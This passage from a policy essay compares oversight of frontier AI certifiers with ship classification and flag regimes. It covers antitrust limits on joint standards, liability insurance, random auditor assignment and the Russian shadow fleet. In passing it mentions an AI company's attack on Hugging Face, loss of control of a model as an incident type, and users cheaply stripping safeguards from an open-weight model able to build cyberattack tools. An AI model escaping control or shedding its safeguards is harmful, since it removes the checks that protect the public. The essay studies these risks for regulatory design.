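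The best arrangement is probably for evaluators to draft the rules and for a public body to approve them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal. The non-profit could inspect certifiers and revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The FRONTIER Act could accommodate this, since it directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments and to consider existing best practice.

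### The antitrust risk

A joint standard is an agreement among competitors, and American antitrust law can punish competitors for agreeing to compete less. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint centres on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say this amounted to a deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they accept that any one company may slow down by itself.

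Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the essay's request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies could begin without an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had tried to get a narrow exemption through Congress earlier in the year.

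The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted protection from rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance. One suggested the prompt use of business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies beforehand whether it expects to challenge their plan, and warned that industries have a long history of restricting competition in the name of safety. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

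Agreeing on a common method for testing models is legally much safer than agreeing to slow down, because developers would still compete on price, quality and release dates. But certifiers that agreed on their fees would be fixing prices, and a certifier could sue for a boycott if developers jointly refused to hire it. The promises that ended the IACS competition case in 2009 are a good guide, because published membership criteria, open working groups and independent appeals would make it harder to use a safety standard to keep newcomers out.

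Fear of antitrust lawsuits may hinder cooperation more than the lawsuits themselves. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation, and that in late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Requesting a review letter for the evaluators' standard would be an easy way to test this. Having the government adopt the standard as its own rule would carry even less legal risk, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation.

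### What would count as a detention

AI certifiers would do too few assessments for a ranking like the Paris MoU's. A regulator could still record individual failures, if it could decide what should count as the equivalent of a detention.

| Event | Who finds out first | Weakness as a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model | The developer | Rewards developers that hide incidents |
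| Emergency order against a model | The government | Very rare |
| Certifier reports that its earlier finding no longer holds | The certifier | Discourages certifiers from correcting mistakes |
| Repeat assessment finds a serious weakness that the certifier missed | The regulator | Expensive, and the two tests must be comparable |

A failed repeat assessment comes closest to a detention, because neither the developer nor its certifier decides when the repeat happens or who carries it out. In the earlier calculation, leniency breaks even when the chance of catching it is one in three. If a certifier with three clients is lenient with one of them, the regulator can reach that chance by repeating one of the three assessments at random, provided the repeat always exposes leniency. If it does so only two times in three, the regulator would have to repeat half of the assessments, or about five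 a year with about ten developers at the top tier.

Incidents should prompt an investigation of the certifier but not count against it automatically. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act, which would give developers 72 hours to report one. The regulator would then ask whether the weakness existed at the last assessment, whether it was within the certifier's scope, and whether the certifier had warned about it. Port officers make a similar exception for damage that a ship's master reports promptly.

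However, the bill would keep the results from the public. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly report on incidents with only anonymous totals, so a customer or insurer couldn't tell which certifier had approved the safeguards that failed. Publishing the certifier's name and the type of failure, without the technical details, would give certifiers a reputation to protect.

### Insurers in place of certifiers

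In the AI Frontiers essay that criticised developer-chosen IVOs in July 2026, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that governments require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers assess them. An insurer could use its own specialists or hire an independent evaluator, and it could refuse cover until the developer fixed a problem. If the insurer overlooked a danger, it would have to pay the victims. Governments would set the minimum cover and check that insurers had enough capital.

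Insurance policies would run for a year and cover the developer as a whole. The insurer would reassess the risk whenever the developer started a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights. Insurers would charge more for systems they found hard to evaluate, so developers would save money by being open with insurers.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they were paying for electrical fires. Manufacturers pay for its tests today. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because people who buy a toaster risk being burned by it, so they demand a safe one. But much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought it.

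#### What happened to the insurers at Lloyd's

Lloyd's underwriters started with the same incentive, but by the time the *Erika* sank, insurers were accepting a certificate from any IACS member instead of judging each ship themselves.

Marine insurers probably had too little at stake to do more. The law limits what a shipowner has to pay, and international funds cover much of the rest after a tanker spill. Insurers also spread their risk over many ships, so one wreck rarely matters much to them. AI insurers could do the same, accepting a report from any licensed certifier and sharing out the risk. Weil concedes that insurers make good inspectors only under certain conditions, including compulsory cover, enough capital and developers bearing a share of the losses.

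The amount of insurance required matters a great deal. The table below uses the earlier example of a developer that could choose a strict, moderate or lenient certifier and might have an accident costing $10 billion. It assumes that the insurer can tell how careful the developer is, that the premium equals the expected claims, and that the developer pays nothing beyond the policy limit.

| Policy limit | Strict: fixes plus premium | Moderate: fixes plus premium | Lenient: fixes plus premium | Cheapest |
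|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $32m | $19m | $10m | Lenient |
| $5 billion | $40m | $35m | $50m | Moderate |
| $10 billion | $50m | $55m | $100m | Strict |

The moderate approach becomes cheapest at a limit of $2.5 billion, and the strict one at $7.5 billion. Even a law that required $1 billion of cover would leave a laxer approach cheapest for this developer.

#### Uninsurable catastrophes and other objections

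Weil admits that no private insurer could cover the worst cases. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much. An insurer facing that loss would go bankrupt whatever premium it had charged, so it would have no more reason to look for such dangers than a paid auditor has. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. If a loss were too large for insurers, all frontier developers could share part of it, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident, and the government could cover the rest.

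Some critics find this too weak, and Weil replies that the same precautions prevent small and large disasters. That seems right for security and containment, where the Hugging Face attack exposed weaknesses that could also lead to something much worse. It is less convincing for a model that helps someone design a pathogen, because there may be no smaller insurance claims to warn the insurer.

Another objection is that insurers have no record of AI accidents to base prices on. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a loss history. The nuclear case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the 1957 law that helped create that insurance also capped what the industry would have to pay.

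The more serious difficulty is that claims would be rare. Even a developer that chose the lenient approach would probably go ten years without an accident. An insurer that charged too little would look successful for most of that time and would attract many developers. Officials could prevent this by checking whether its premiums and capital matched the risk, but they would then need some of the AI expertise that Weil hopes to spare them.

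Insurers would be good at choosing and paying assessors for harms that happen often enough to cost them money. For rare and extreme risks, developers would still need a certifier that answers to the regulator. Weil suggests amending the FRONTIER Act to add insurance. Congress would also have to narrow the bill's immunity for IVOs. Otherwise, an insurer that assessed developers as a licensed IVO could claim immunity from the losses it was supposed to bear.

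### Who picks and who pays

The best evidence on taking the choice of inspector away from the inspected company comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. On paper, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants chose the auditors and often paid them less than proper measurements would have cost.

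Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator over two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms, and randomly placed half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
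- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some firms audited plants under both systems and reported more truthfully for those under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

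The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from honest reports. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state.

For AI, the most important result may be that the threat of losing certification, the main safeguard in the IVO proposals, had done so little. Random assignment addresses the problem more directly, because a certifier can't lose a client that can't dismiss it. In the earlier formula, *p*, the chance that a dissatisfied client leaves, falls to zero, so the certifier gains nothing from leniency unless the developer offers a bribe or a later job.

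Random assignment would be much harder with AI than it was in Gujarat, where an auditor spent about three days a year at each plant and could start work at a new one almost immediately. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models. The groups also specialise, with Apollo Research concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a lottery could easily pick the wrong one. Many experts own shares in the developers and would have to withdraw from some assessments. If there were three certifiers and one had a conflict of interest, the lottery would choose between only two, and a developer could try to win over both in advance.

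Until there are more certifiers, the regulator could choose one for each developer for a fixed term of perhaps three years. The developer could object to a specific conflict of interest but not to a certifier's strictness. A lead certifier could bring in specialists, as the FRONTIER Act already allows, and a levy on developers could pay for the work. The bill would charge large developers a registration fee, so a levy would extend that idea. Letting the regulator choose certifiers would also give officials more power over developers, and a government in a dispute with one of them could choose a hostile certifier. Drawing lots among the suitable firms, even if there were only two, would limit that risk.

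Repeat checks should work well for AI certifiers, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the certifier tested, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The regulator could also plant a known weakness in a model and see which certifiers found it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

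Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how well a system without full random assignment would work. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but not from a randomised comparison. A regulator with ten frontier developers could not run a large enough experiment to separate the effects.

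## Operators who leave the system: false flags and uncertified models

Controls on flags and classification societies work by making it harder to enter ports and to get insurance, loans and contracts, so an owner who can do without these loses little by leaving the system. Few cargoes paid well enough to make leaving worthwhile until governments imposed sanctions on oil.

### Why sanctions created a second market

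Iran, Venezuela and North Korea had used hidden fleets for years when Western governments capped the price of Russian crude in December 2022. Under the cap, Western shipping companies and insurers could handle the oil only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, estimates that the earlier shadow fleet had about 200 ships. More than 1,600 tankers worked in the shadow market at some point between January 2021 and November 2023. That count includes ships that took part only briefly, so comparing the two figures overstates the growth.

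In June 2026 the average price of Russia's main export crude was $63.18 a barrel, while the cap set by the EU and Britain had fallen to $44.10, according to *June 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden and Levi, 2026), published by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank. A tanker with 100,000 tonnes of crude holds about 730,000 barrels, so a seller who ignored the cap could take about $14 million more per cargo than one who obeyed it. In the earlier illustration, expected detentions cost an owner about $171,000 a year more under Cameroon's flag than under Liberia's, which is little more than 1 per cent of the extra money from a single cargo.

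To collect the money, the seller needs a ship that can operate without Western insurance and finance, and a buyer whose government doesn't enforce the price cap. China and India have bought 86 per cent of Russia's crude exports since the cap began. Old ships suit the trade because their owners risk losing only a few more years of legal work. Of the 157 shadow tankers that carried Russian oil in June, 42 per cent were at least 20 years old.

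Wickenden and Levi found that mainstream tankers, those owned or insured in the sanctioning countries, still carried 43 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil in June, while sanctioned shadow tankers carried 54 per cent. France's defence minister puts the shadow fleet's share higher, at about 80 per cent, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*.

### Papers with no state behind them

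Changing flags quickly is the simplest method, and it can be legal. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Liberia removed a Russian state company's tankers from its register and Gabon soon registered them. A ship can often find a new flag within days, and no binding rule requires registers to warn one another. The association through which Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands share such warnings had only 13 member registers.

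When real registers refuse a ship, its owner may turn to a false one. False registries issue forged certificates, sometimes in the names of countries that have no international register, according to an IMO statement in The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026). Landlocked Malawi was one of the most common false flags among tankers carrying Russian oil in 2025, and its government asked IMO for help that July. Lloyd's List's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries* also reports false flags of Aruba, Botswana, Mali and Tonga.

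Ships flying false flags often have no classification society to survey them. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* reports that 356 of the 529 ships in IMO's count this spring had none. Other owners can use a little-known society outside IACS, or the Russian register, which kept certifying ships after IACS expelled it. Insurance can be equally doubtful. RUSI cites Ro Marine, a sham insurer based in Norway that claimed to cover oil tankers but had no money or regulatory approval. If one of those tankers had spilled its cargo, the coastal state would have discovered this when it tried to claim the cleanup costs. Wickenden and Levi estimate that cleaning up a spill from a badly insured tanker could cost taxpayers more than €1 billion.

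### Why two counts of false flags disagree

IMO's database listed 470 ships under false flags at the end of 2025, 529 in April 2026 and 587 in late November. Nearly 40 member states have reported that somebody used their flag without permission. CREA's count of false-flagged tankers fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. Both trends can be right, because CREA counts only tankers in the Russian trade.

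| | IMO | CREA |
|---|---|---|
| Which ships | All types, anywhere | Shadow vessels carrying Russian fossil fuels |
| When a ship enters the count | The country confirms that it never registered the ship, or no longer does | The ship's latest flag change at the end of the month was to a false flag |
| When it leaves | It registers under a new flag | It changes to a valid flag, or carries no cargo for two years |

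IMO's total includes bulk carriers, container ships and small craft. It also depends on countries reporting misuse, so it can rise because more governments are checking. CREA's snapshot misses ships that used a false flag only for a few weeks between two month-ends. *Flags of inconvenience*, an earlier CREA study, counted 113 shadow vessels that had flown a false flag at some point in the first nine months of 2025.

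Enforcement can raise IMO's figure for false flags. Cameroon had become the second-largest flag for sanctioned tankers in the Russian trade, behind Russia, and began removing them from its register this spring. Of the 22 that left the register in May, 18 had no valid flag when Wickenden and Levi checked. A ship that keeps flying Cameroon's flag after removal is falsely flagged, even if it was properly registered a month earlier.

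### What the boardings achieved

In 2026 European navies began to use their right to board ships suspected of having no nationality much more often. *Europe Targets Shadow Fleet Tankers Falsely Flying Cameroon Flag, Sources Say* (Irish and Saul, 2026) reports that on 8 June the EU authorised its Mediterranean naval mission to stop and detain suspected shadow tankers. Six days later British marines seized their first such tanker, the *Smyrtos*, in the English Channel. Britain could treat the ship as stateless because Cameroon had struck it off its register in May.

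A CREA study, summarised in The Maritime Executive's September 2026 article *CREA*, counted about 13 tankers boarded and detained in European waters in the first half of the year. If all 13 had false flags, and between 45 and 101 such tankers were in the trade at any time, each had a roughly 13 to 29 per cent risk of detention over six months, which is enough to worry owners. *Vessels with false or unknown flags have virtually disappeared* (Kravtsev, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) found that such ships had almost vanished from Russia's Baltic shipments. At least one tanker that Cameroon struck off its register now sails to India around southern Africa to avoid navies, which makes its oil more expensive to deliver.

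Other tanker operators judged the risk acceptable. The Insider's *At least 11 Russian “shadow fleet” ships passed through the English Channel* (2026) found that most of the fleet avoided the Channel in the twelve days after the *Smyrtos* seizure, but at least 11 ships went through.

#### Moving to the Russian register

Many of the ships that gave up false flags stayed in the trade and registered in Russia. The table shows where sanctioned tankers in the Russian trade were registered, using Wickenden and Levi's figures.

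| Flag | Earlier number | End of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 193 at its peak | 14 |
| Gabon | 127 in early 2024 | 0 |
| Comoros | 107 in mid-2025 | 14 |
| Cameroon | 143 in early 2026 | 116 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 2 in December 2025 | 27 |
| Russia | 125 at the end of 2024 | 219 |

Each time a register closed, some of its ships moved to the next one willing to take them. The KSE Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, attributes the shift to Russia's flag to diplomatic pressure on other registers and to boardings of tankers. Ship-tracking data reported by gCaptain early this year showed that nearly 70 shadow tankers had begun broadcasting Russia as their flag since May 2025. About 40 of them switched after American, British and French forces began a series of boardings and seizures in December, but about 30 had switched earlier, so the timing only partly supports boardings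 as a cause.

Russia had avoided putting its own flag on these ships because other countries' flags hid its connection to them. When it did use its own flag, it lost that concealment but gained legal protection. ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from an Estonian defence think tank, argues that the Russian flag removes the best legal ground Europeans have for boarding, since the ship is no longer stateless. For example, French forces detained the tanker *Boracay* in September 2025, and a court later sentenced its captain in his absence to a year in prison. By January it was sailing again as the *Phoenix*, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Shadow Fleet Continues to Sail* points out that navies can no longer board it on the old grounds.

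A genuine flag should at least give coastal states a government to deal with after an accident, but this hasn't worked well so far. When the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in the Mediterranean in March, Russia did not organise a salvage and left Libya, Malta and Italy to manage the wreck.

The EU and Russia both acted again in the past week. On 1 December an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Two days later, President Putin signed an order to speed up the registration of large ships up to 25 years old and waive some of their permits, including licences for dangerous cargo (The Maritime Executive, *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet*). On 4 December, 17 states, Ukraine and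 the EU promised in Paris to carry out more boardings.

#### When a good certifier refuses

Classification societies have also been removing ships. MarineLink's *India's Ship Certifier Cancels Certification for More Than 200 Vessels Amidst Sanctions* (2026) reports that the Indian Register of Shipping has removed 235 ships since 2023 because of sanctions, mostly oil tankers, totaling about 13 million gross tons. The register's chairman, Arun Sharma, said it cannot control what a ship carries after joining, so an acceptable tanker today may load Iranian oil tomorrow.

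Removing a ship from class makes it harder for the ship to get insurance and enter some ports, but it also ends the surveys. If the owner can't find another competent society, the tanker keeps sailing and nobody measures its steel. Societies that check safety and also enforce sanctions therefore have to choose between protecting their reputation and continuing to inspect a dangerous ship. Removal is the better choice if the owner still needs what class provides, because the owner may then give up the sanctioned cargo. It does less good if the owner has already found buyers and insurers elsewhere.

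### Flag states that can control their ships but won't

There is a legal argument for boarding some ships even when their registration is genuine. It depends on whether the government that registered them is willing to control them. Its ability to do so is less in question now, because the records of Liberia and the Marshall Islands have largely answered critics of open registries who questioned whether a small state could control foreign-owned ships.

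International law gives a flag state exclusive jurisdiction so that its ships can sail freely and so that somebody keeps them in order. A government that knowingly shelters ships evading the rules has given up keeping them in order, so it can't invoke its jurisdiction to stop other states from enforcing the law on board. The ships would keep their nationality and registration.

The main obstacle to this argument is the 1999 *Saiga* judgment, which held that a state can't refuse to recognise a ship's flag because the genuine link is missing. Supporters reply that the judges confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must respect the flag state's exclusive control. They also read the drafting history differently. In 1958 El Salvador proposed deleting the words about recognition because it thought they violated state sovereignty, and no other delegation commented on the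 clause in the final debate. On this reading, the deletion protected the right to register ships and has no bearing on governments that refuse to control them.

That is a reasonable reading, but a court would still have to overcome the tribunal's view that the remedy for poor control is a report to the flag state. The historical precedents also fit this reading poorly, because they concerned governments that couldn't control ships. In 1826 Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships, and in 1854 France refused to recognise a Swiss maritime flag. The British order described the Greek authorities as willing but unable, so it supports refusing recognition when a government can't control its ships, but not when it is able and unwilling.

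Proving unwillingness would take time. The argument's procedure begins with formal reports to the flag state and contact with its senior politicians, who may not know what a private company is doing in their country's name. Many flag states would probably cooperate, because they earn so little from the business. The Cook Islands expected only NZ$66,000 a year from a register that about 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined in 2024. Gabon, the Comoros and Cameroon all removed ships under pressure, without a new legal doctrine. The argument would matter most against Russia, which openly shelters the fleet. But Russia has already sent a fighter jet and a warship to escort tankers, and a better legal case wouldn't make it safer to board one.

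### Who could do without an AI certificate

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the shadow fleet yet, partly because few places require a certificate. The developers and users most likely to ignore a future requirement are those who don't need the access a certificate would give them.

#### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own computers, change it and pass it on. Once the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them, and a certifier cannot make anyone stop using the model.

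In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, written with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees, both chaired by Republicans, warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. They also report that users can remove the safeguards from the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer had found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier.

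A certificate that depends on safeguards is weaker for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, but they would have to judge an open-weight model as if it had none. Few of the most capable models would pass on that basis, so an honest verifier would often refuse to certify them.

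The companies in the report chose Chinese models for ordinary reasons. The models are cheap, companies can adapt them to their own work, and the chairmen accept that running them on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

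Open-weight models also have broader advantages. A company that holds its own copy doesn't depend on a supplier that might raise prices or close the service, and independent researchers can study the model without the developer's permission. The committees themselves want more such models, as long as they are American. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with the same aim. An American open-weight model would be just as hard to recall, so these proposals address dependence on China but not the certification problem.

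The chairmen's other recommendations are closer to certification. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they include a standard for tracing a model's origin, a list of the AI components in each product, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The ban would give some suppliers a reason to hide where a model came from, as sanctions did with oil. A digital fingerprint wouldn't reveal the origin of a model that somebody had adapted, and a file that its user can edit has no equivalent of a ship's permanent IMO number.

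A government could still require large companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to use only tested models, because they have American offices, contracts and customers. Oil companies similarly refuse to hire certain tankers. The rule would need a transition period, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months. Criminals would ignore the rule, so it would not have stopped whoever broke into several South Korean banks this autumn using, according to the committees, a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

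#### Developers with a large home market

Russia can manage without European ports because China and India buy its oil. A developer with enough customers at home could ignore foreign certifiers in the same way. In the earlier example, complying with a market's rules was worthwhile only if that market supplied more than about half a per cent of the developer's revenue. Many Chinese developers have a very large home market and a government that wants them to succeed. An American developer could also decide that Europe isn't worth the trouble, though Europe usually makes up a bigger share of its sales than of a Chinese developer's.

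Such a developer may still be supervised. China regulates AI services offered to its own public, and a model's lack of European papers isn't evidence of its quality either way. But other countries lose the chance to check for themselves. They would still have some influence through hardware, as with the American rule on remote access to chips, but only until the developer could train on domestic chips. Revenue thresholds are a weak substitute, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from a widely used model and so stay below the FRONTIER Act's audit thresholds.

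#### False claims of certification

A developer could advertise an audit that never took place or buy a certificate from a body that exists only as a website. A more likely problem is that a company adapts a certified model, removes some of its safeguards, and keeps advertising the certificate even though it no longer describes the product. This resembles a ship that keeps flying a flag after its registration has ended.

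Buyers can guard against false certificates by checking with the issuer. A licensing office could publish every certificate it recognises, with the exact model version each one covers, so that buyers don't have to trust a document from the seller. The IMO has built a similar database, meant to list every country's official ship register, but false flags have multiplied since work on it began in 2019. A public register protects buyers who want to know whether a certificate is real, such as a bank choosing a supplier, but it doesn't stop those who willingly accept a false one because it is cheaper, as some oil traders do.

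### A tanker has to come back to port

Even the worst shadow tanker must load somewhere, sail a route that satellites can follow and deliver its cargo. It also needs fuel, a crew and eventually a repair yard. Navies can therefore affect the whole trade by boarding a few ships, and each ship they hold cannot carry oil.

Seizing one copy of a model doesn't stop the others from working. A website can stop offering the download, but it can't remove the files that people already have. A country can't send a released model back for repairs either. If testers find a dangerous ability after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. For the most dangerous open-weight models, checks would have to come before release, while the developer still holds the only copy. The nearest equivalent in shipping is the surveyor who examines the hull in the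 yard before the owner takes delivery.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware, and operators of big data centres could refuse to host one that a government had banned. Their refusal would hamper a service with millions of users more than it would hamper an attacker who needs one rented server for a weekend.

Open-weight models are easier to inspect than ships or private models, because any government laboratory can download one on the day it appears and examine it without permission. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology has already rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. Such ratings can help companies decide which models to avoid, but they can also help attackers choose one to download.
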